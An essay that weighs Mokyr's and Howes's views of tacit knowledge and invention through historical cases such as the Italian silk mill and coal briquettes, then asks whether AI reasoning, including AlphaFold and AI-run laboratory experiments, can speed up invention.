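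Mokyr thinks that on the eve of the Industrial Revolution Britain's most skilled workers were better than those anywhere else, and that the difference was critical. If so, a country with good inventors and fewer such workers should have had to import them. According to *The Last Crusade*, a Progress Forum post that contrasts this theory with Robert Allen's, France did. Its inventors included Jacques de Vaucanson, who built a lathe with a sliding tool-holder around 1750, some forty years before the Englishman Henry Maudslay.

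Allen argues that British wages were high compared with the prices of coal and capital, so labour-saving machines were profitable in Britain and not elsewhere. The French demand for British engineers counts against this a little, since there was little reason to hire someone to build an unprofitable machine. But the French state often paid, and it had reasons other than profit.

The best evidence that books were not enough may be an example that the economic historian Carlo Cipolla made well known in the 1970s. In 1607 Vittorio Zonca published an engraving of the water-powered mills that Italians used to twist silk into thread. A copy of his book was on the open shelves of the Bodleian Library in Oxford by 1620. England had no successful mill of this kind until about 1721, after John Lombe had gone to Italy to study the machines at first hand. When the patent held by his half-brother Thomas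 expired in 1732, Parliament refused to extend it and gave Thomas £14,000 instead, on condition that he supply a model for others to study.

Zonca's drawing might still have been good enough, but not have reached the people who could use it. Most people who used the Bodleian were not in the silk business, and a silk manufacturer in 1650 may never have heard of Zonca. Mokyr thinks eighteenth-century societies solved this problem.

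Unwritten knowledge can also disappear when people stop using it. Rajagopalan suggested to Howes that Britain was no longer a country of tinkerers, and mentioned Korean and Japanese sunscreen and Chinese electric cars. Howes replied that the ability was probably dormant, and that such abilities may "stagnate and decay away" if people have no outlet for them. He said Britain led the world in nuclear power until about the 1970s, then stopped building plants while France carried on, though he added that he isn't a historian of the twentieth century.

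### How much could people write down?

Some know-how can't be put into words, but some is unwritten only because nobody has had a reason to write it down. From the middle of the eighteenth century, a growing number of people in Britain had a reason. William Shipley got the idea for the Society of Arts, now the Royal Society of Arts, from horse racing. He had noticed that owners spent fortunes on breeding horses to win quite small prizes, and thought that prizes might encourage useful inventions in the same way. The society soon refused to reward anything patented, because it wanted to pay for improvements that the market neglected. It published the improvements it rewarded and kept models of them for visitors to examine.

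By the 1840s the society had turned to exhibitions. Howes told Rajagopalan that these were valuable because they showed manufacturers what others could already make and showed customers what they ought to demand. A manufacturer who learns that a thing is possible, and sees roughly how it is put together, can often work out the rest, even though an exhibition doesn't teach skills such as casting iron. Meanwhile, workers ran their own mechanics' institutions, where they taught themselves the theory of mechanics and the principles of design. The French state copied these and paid for them, and by the 1850s British reformers envied the French version.

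Patents changed in the same direction. By the later eighteenth century, inventors had to describe their inventions in writing instead of promising to train workers. In *Liardet v Johnson* (1778), Lord Mansfield held that the description must be full enough for someone who already knew the trade to make the invention from it.

Kendall could use Harrison's drawings because he was already a superb watchmaker. Much newer technology has also required more than written instructions. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. He found that none had succeeded using published papers alone, even though their physicists had every relevant journal in the library. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with someone whose laser worked. Print and drawings greatly reduced how much people had to learn face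 to face, but they mostly helped readers who had already learned a related skill that way.

### The coal briquette

Other inventions needed hardly any skill that people didn't already have. In his 2025 newsletter post *All Fired Up*, Howes describes one such invention, the coal briquette, which people invented, forgot and reinvented over several centuries. Briquettes are made by mixing leftover coal dust with something sticky and pressing it into lumps that burn like coal.

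In 1603 Hugh Plat, an English writer on household inventions, published a recipe for balls of coal fuel. Researching Food History's *Coal snowballs for fuel* (2015) includes part of it. Plat told readers to gather loam after a few frosts, when it crumbles more easily, dissolve it in water, mix in pounded coal and shape the mixture like snowballs. In 1628 somebody offered the public a "new kind of fire" that was cheap and good "in these deare times of fuell", according to the title given in the Wellcome Collection's *Briquets (Fuel)*. A 1716 version used black mud from the Thames.

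In 1739 the Royal Society printed William Hanbury's *An Account of Coal-Balls Made at Liege*. Hanbury had seen people make them in Liège, had made some there himself, and had burned coal and clay at home for more than ten years, in the kitchen, laundry, parlour and library. His recipe was one part clay to two parts coal dust, though with some clays the proportions could be reversed. He said the right mixture "must be found by Experience", and advised beginners to use too much coal at first, because people are easily put off by a failed experiment.

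A little tacit knowledge was involved, but anyone could acquire it in an afternoon with a bucket. The earlier work had not been entirely forgotten either, since Hanbury knew about Plat, the 1628 paper and the 1716 recipe. The instructions were in print in English, and Hanbury's appeared in the country's best-known scientific journal. Howes explains the late arrival of the flying shuttle by the habit of overlooking improvements, but that doesn't explain this case very well either, because several people had noticed the improvement and were trying to sell it.

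Cost is a better explanation. Clay gives no heat, so a household burning balls that are one-third clay needs at least one and a half times as much fuel by weight as one burning coal, and at least three times as much if the balls are two-thirds clay. The saving comes entirely from the dust being nearly free. In Liège it was, because the mines next to the town threw it away. In London somebody had to collect it from a coal merchant's yard, mix it with clay and shape it into balls, preferably in summer, and then store them until winter. Hanbury had the space to do this, but a family that bought its coal a little at a time probably did not. The 1628 title suggests that the idea appealed most when fuel was expensive, and it would have lost its appeal when prices fell.

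Coal was slow to enter London homes, and a lack of know-how does not seem to be the whole reason. An essay quoted in the online discussion *how coal really won* reports that by the 1300s monks at Durham, Jarrow and Lindisfarne were burning the local sulphurous coal with chimneys and iron grates. Ships carried coal from the Tyne to London for centuries, so many people could have passed this knowledge on.

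Briquette-making became a large industry in the nineteenth century, when manufacturers in South Wales had great heaps of dust from a brittle coal that was excellent for raising steam. They bound the dust with pitch, which burns, and pressed it by machine into blocks up to about a foot long. Steamship operators and railways bought the blocks because they stacked neatly, kept well and gave about as much heat as good coal.

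## Can reasoning alone, including an AI's, produce inventions?

A reader of Howes's cases may conclude that thinking is the easy part of invention, and that even a brilliant AI will have to wait while people build things and try them. Howes's 2024 paper on AI, *Can the UK Become Competitive on Text-and-Data Mining for AI?*, compares the copyright rules that Britain, Japan, Singapore and the EU apply to companies that copy text and images to train AI, but does not discuss whether an AI could invent anything. He also did not mention AI in his Works in Progress podcast interview of July 2025 or in his essay on Mokyr that October. The argument below is therefore an inference from his historical work, and none of these pieces shows that he would accept it.

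1. In Howes's cases, a sound idea was seldom enough to produce a working invention.
2. What people lacked was usually repeated trials and tacit skill.
3. An AI that only reasons over text has neither.
4. So better reasoning moves the bottleneck to testing and making, and inventions do not arrive much faster.

### Was a sound idea seldom enough?

Longitude fits this claim best, since people knew the methods long before they could use them. The recoinage of 1560 is a more mixed case. In the Works in Progress podcast, Howes gives a lot of credit to Thomas Smith, an official who wrote a dialogue about why prices were rising while he was out of favour in the late 1540s. In it, a landlord, a merchant and a craftsman give their views, and a learned doctor, who speaks for Smith, explains that the debased coins are to blame. Smith had worked this out at a desk, and Howes thinks it helped change England's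 course. Reasoning was therefore very important in his account, although German refiners were needed to get the copper out.

Some of the other inventions Howes discusses barely needed a workshop. The Roots of Progress' *Why did it take so long* collects essays on inventions that came late, including Howes's on the optical telegraph and on role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons. A role-playing game is mostly a set of rules, and writing one requires no apprenticeship, though someone has to play it a few times to see whether it is fun.

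Howes's cases are also a small sample that he picked for other reasons. Brian Potter, who writes about the history of manufacturing and construction, tried a more systematic approach, using the AI model Claude to estimate how early each of a wide range of inventions could have been made. The economist Alex Tabarrok summarises the estimates in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026). By these estimates, most of the inventions could not have come much earlier than they did. Powered flight, for example, needed an engine that was powerful for its weight. Such engines appeared around 1880, so the earliest feasible date was the late 1880s, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903.

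In a passage that (Roughly) Daily quotes, Potter distinguishes early versions of an invention from useful ones. John Loud patented a ballpoint pen in 1888, but László Bíró usually gets credit for a useful one in 1938, because good ballpoints are surprisingly hard to manufacture. This supports the claim that the difficulty of making inventions often delayed them. But Claude had to estimate the earliest possible dates from written records, so it could easily have missed a skill that nobody recorded. If it did, some inventions were even less overdue than they look.

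### What a reader of text would miss

In *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*, the physicist Iulia Georgescu and the Harvard engineer Venkatesh Narayanamurti argue in detail that text is too little to learn from. They compare scientific knowledge to an iceberg. The tip is the published literature, about 170 million items in one large database. Only about 35 per cent of these are open access, and publishers' deals with AI companies bring the share available for training to a little under half. Laboratory notebooks, manuals and technical reports lie below the surface. The next layer down is what people in a laboratory know from experience and tell one another over lunch, including most of their failed attempts.

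Published information can also be wrong. The Wright brothers calculated the lift of their gliders by multiplying the wing's area, the square of the airspeed, a number for the wing's shape and angle, and a general coefficient for air pressure. The usual value of that coefficient, in pounds, square feet and miles per hour, was 0.005, and it had been in print since the eighteenth century. Their 1901 glider produced about a third of the lift they expected. The correct value is about 0.0033, so the old figure alone made the predicted lift 50 per cent too high. The brothers then built a wind tunnel and tested some 200 small wings. Other experimenters had already published lower values, so a very good reader might have distrusted 0.005, but somebody had to take measurements to know which value was right.

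One problem with applying this to AI is that people can write down more than they do. Georgescu and Narayanamurti accept this, and suggest that AI tools could collect failures from many laboratories' notebooks and turn them into guides. They also mention a journal that publishes films of experiments, though they doubt that watching can replace doing. They think robots will eventually have to practise in the laboratory, as PhD students do.

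The other problem is that current AI systems do more than read. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. A model that has made millions of attempts at programming problems has plenty of experience of failure. Its learning is stored in billions of numerical settings, and neither the model nor its developers can fully put it into words. This would be a good candidate for "tacit knowledge" if we applied the term to machines. Kohli (2026), who leads scientific research at Google DeepMind, writes of "machine intuition". So an AI may well have the equivalent of craft skill in software, where it can practise, and still lack it in glassblowing.

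Tamara Winter of the publisher Stripe Press thinks language models can state a procedure but, "for now", lack judgment. She asked three chatbots to design a perfume that smelled of jasmine just opening on the Californian coast, and all three gave her conventional lists of ingredients. A master perfumer working on a jasmine brief spent most of his time making tiny changes to single ingredients and smelling the results. The comparison is a little unfair, because Winter judged the chatbots' recipes by reading them, and the chatbots could not smell the results and try again. A perfumer who had to submit a recipe without smelling it might also have chosen conventional ingredients, so her test is better evidence that feedback matters than that the models lack judgment.

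### How many trials can reasoning replace?

Even if an AI cannot do the practical work, it could reduce the amount needed. Suppose a project takes four months of reading and planning and eight months of experiments. An AI that makes the reading and planning almost instant cuts the total from twelve months to eight, which makes the project 1.5 times as fast. Further improvement at reading cannot speed it up any more. But if the AI also chooses experiments so well that two months of them are enough, the project takes two months and is six times as fast. The claim about the bottleneck therefore depends on the assumption that the number of trials stays about the same.

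Howes has written about a problem that reasoning alone did not solve. In his 2022 essay on prizes for Works in Progress, he likens the search for longitude to predicting the shape of a protein. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and its shape largely determines what it does. Chemists can read the sequence quite easily, but finding the shape is hard. According to *A new golden age of discovery* (2024), an essay from Google DeepMind, finding one structure by x-ray crystallography costs about $100,000 and sometimes takes years.

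Since 1994 a contest called CASP has tested methods for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence. Every two years, the organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have just found but not yet published, and teams try to predict the shapes. The main score averages the percentages of the chain predicted to within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of its true position. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold came first in 2018. In 2020 its successor, AlphaFold 2, had a median score of 92.4, which is close to what experiments achieve. Its typical error along the backbone of the chain was about 1 ångström, less than the width of an atom, while the next best team's was 2.8.

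Howes says that people had already sketched out methods for this problem, and that these only needed refining and newer computing. This is about half right. One of the main ideas AlphaFold used was old. If two parts of a chain touch, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so parts that vary together across related species are probably neighbours. But the neural network that used this idea so well was largely a new design, and its jump in accuracy surprised many people in the field.

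AlphaFold 2 also learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had deposited in a public archive over half a century. At $100,000 each, they would cost $17 billion to replace. Many came from crystallography, where getting a protein to form a good crystal takes a lot of trial and error and is notoriously hard to teach. So trials and tacit skill were essential here too, but other people had already supplied them. AlphaFold could use the resulting structures without learning to grow crystals. Mayer was in a similar position when he fitted his tables of the Moon to observations.

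This is a serious objection to the inference. AlphaFold's public database now holds 200 million predicted structures, far more than laboratories could have determined by experiment, and for many purposes a prediction is good enough. But few fields have fifty years of results in a common format. And a chemist who knows a protein's shape still has to find a drug that fits it and test the drug on people.

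### When the AI runs the trials

More recent systems plan experiments as well as making predictions. Co-Scientist, from Google DeepMind, and Robin, from the nonprofit FutureHouse, both propose hypotheses, design experiments and analyse the data. According to Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, each did in hours the reading, hypothesis-refining and data interpretation that would normally take a team weeks or months. Robin identified a possible treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness, though people did the laboratory work.

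Chemistry World's *Could AI research assistants speed up scientific discovery?* reports that the developers hope to find many new uses for approved drugs in this way. Howes's 2022 essay suggests prizes for research into whether existing foods, drinks and off-label medicines work, because no pharmaceutical company has a reason to study something it cannot patent. The same problem applies to any plausible uses that AI finds for old drugs, since somebody still has to pay for a trial of each one.

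Robots can make some trials much easier to run. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment in which the model GPT-5 directed an automated laboratory to find a cheaper recipe for making proteins in a mixture of cell contents, without living cells. GPT-5 chose the mixtures, robots prepared and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to choose the next round. The experiment tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds, whereas John Harrison made four designs of timekeeper in almost thirty years. The resulting recipe made a gram of protein for about $422, roughly 40 per cent less than the previous best of $698.

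This shows that an AI doesn't have to work without trials. It is weaker evidence that AI can do without human skill, because people still handled the reagents and improved the procedures, and the laboratory's engineers had already reduced the handwork to moving small volumes of liquid between standard plates. The project also had a known method and a clear score, which makes it the kind of refinement that Howes thinks suits a prize. The team tested the recipe on only one protein, so it may not work as well on others.

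### Mathematics

Georgescu and Narayanamurti write that automated research has yet to produce a major breakthrough, with the apparent exception of mathematics, where they had in mind problems from Paul Erdős's collection. That exception has become much bigger. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. In October 2026 OpenAI posted solutions to, or progress on, 372 of them.

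Georgescu and Narayanamurti attribute AI's success in mathematics partly to how completely mathematicians write things down. It must also help that checking a proof is itself reasoning, which a computer can often do. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45 per cent of OpenAI's papers came with proof code that a computer could check. Errors still got through elsewhere, and the company withdrew three papers the next day because of a wrong sign. Nobody could have checked Harrison's watch this way, because part of the question was how its oil and spring would behave in the tropics.

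But some inventions are close to mathematics. Napier's logarithms saved labour and were as useful to a navigator as many instruments, and he produced them by thinking and calculating. Codes, algorithms and auction designs are similar. Reasoning alone can produce inventions of this kind, and an AI can do that reasoning. They would be hard to exclude under Howes's broad definition of invention.

### A tireless searcher

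Howes's work also gives a reason to expect a lot from AI. If feasible inventions go unmade for centuries because hardly anyone looks for them, an AI that searches continuously could find a great many. "Innovators are still very rare," he writes in the Works in Progress essay, and he doubts that announcing a prize turns ordinary people into innovators. It might be easier to run more copies of an AI than to create more human innovators.

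How much such a search would find depends on how many good ideas have been overlooked. Potter's results suggest there are few, since most inventions on his list came soon after they became possible. Marginal Revolution names the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete as the most overdue, followed by the Jacquard loom and canning. The stethoscope supports the case for searching, because René Laennec's first one, in 1816, was a rolled-up sheaf of paper that any doctor could have made.

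Humphry Davy suggested in print in 1800 that nitrous oxide might be useful in surgery, but dentists and surgeons didn't take up anaesthetics for more than forty years. Anyone who read Davy's book during that time could have found the idea, but nobody was willing to try it on a patient. A written suggestion from an AI might have had no more effect than Davy's did.

Potter's list cannot settle the matter, because it contains only inventions that somebody eventually made and leaves out any useful devices that nobody has thought of. An AI might overlook those too. Howes says that improvement begins when a person notices a particular fault, like the conference name tags that kept flipping over. An AI that learns about the world from text will mostly know about faults that someone has already complained about.

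### What has happened in laboratories

If reasoning has become easy and testing has not, untested ideas should be piling up, and some evidence suggests they are. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they thought it saved them almost seven hours a week. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing and checking. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, likewise treats validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

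These are scientists' own estimates, and a longer list of hypotheses is not necessarily a problem. A scientist with fifty untested ideas and a good way of ranking them may be better off than one with five. The survey is also weak evidence about tacit knowledge, because a backlog can grow for lack of money, machine time or permission as well as skilled people. A quarter of the scientists reported that their backlogs had shrunk, which is hard to explain if AI helps only with the thinking.

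*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, tests skill more directly. In it, 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a real laboratory, whereas earlier studies of this kind had at most ten participants or covered only short tasks. One group could use leading AI models, and the other could use the internet but not AI. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, but a gap of that size could be due to chance.

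So few people finished in either group that, even if AI had doubled the true completion rate, the trial would more likely than not have failed to detect it. The low completion rates are more informative. Both groups had plenty of written instructions, yet more than nine in ten people did not finish. We would expect this if the novices lacked manual skill, but they may also have needed more time. To tell the difference, the researchers would have needed a third group taught at the bench by an experienced technician. The models also date from mid-2025, several generations ago. A newer one that watched through a camera and corrected mistakes as they happened would be closer to the remote apprenticeship that Howes thinks video makes possible.
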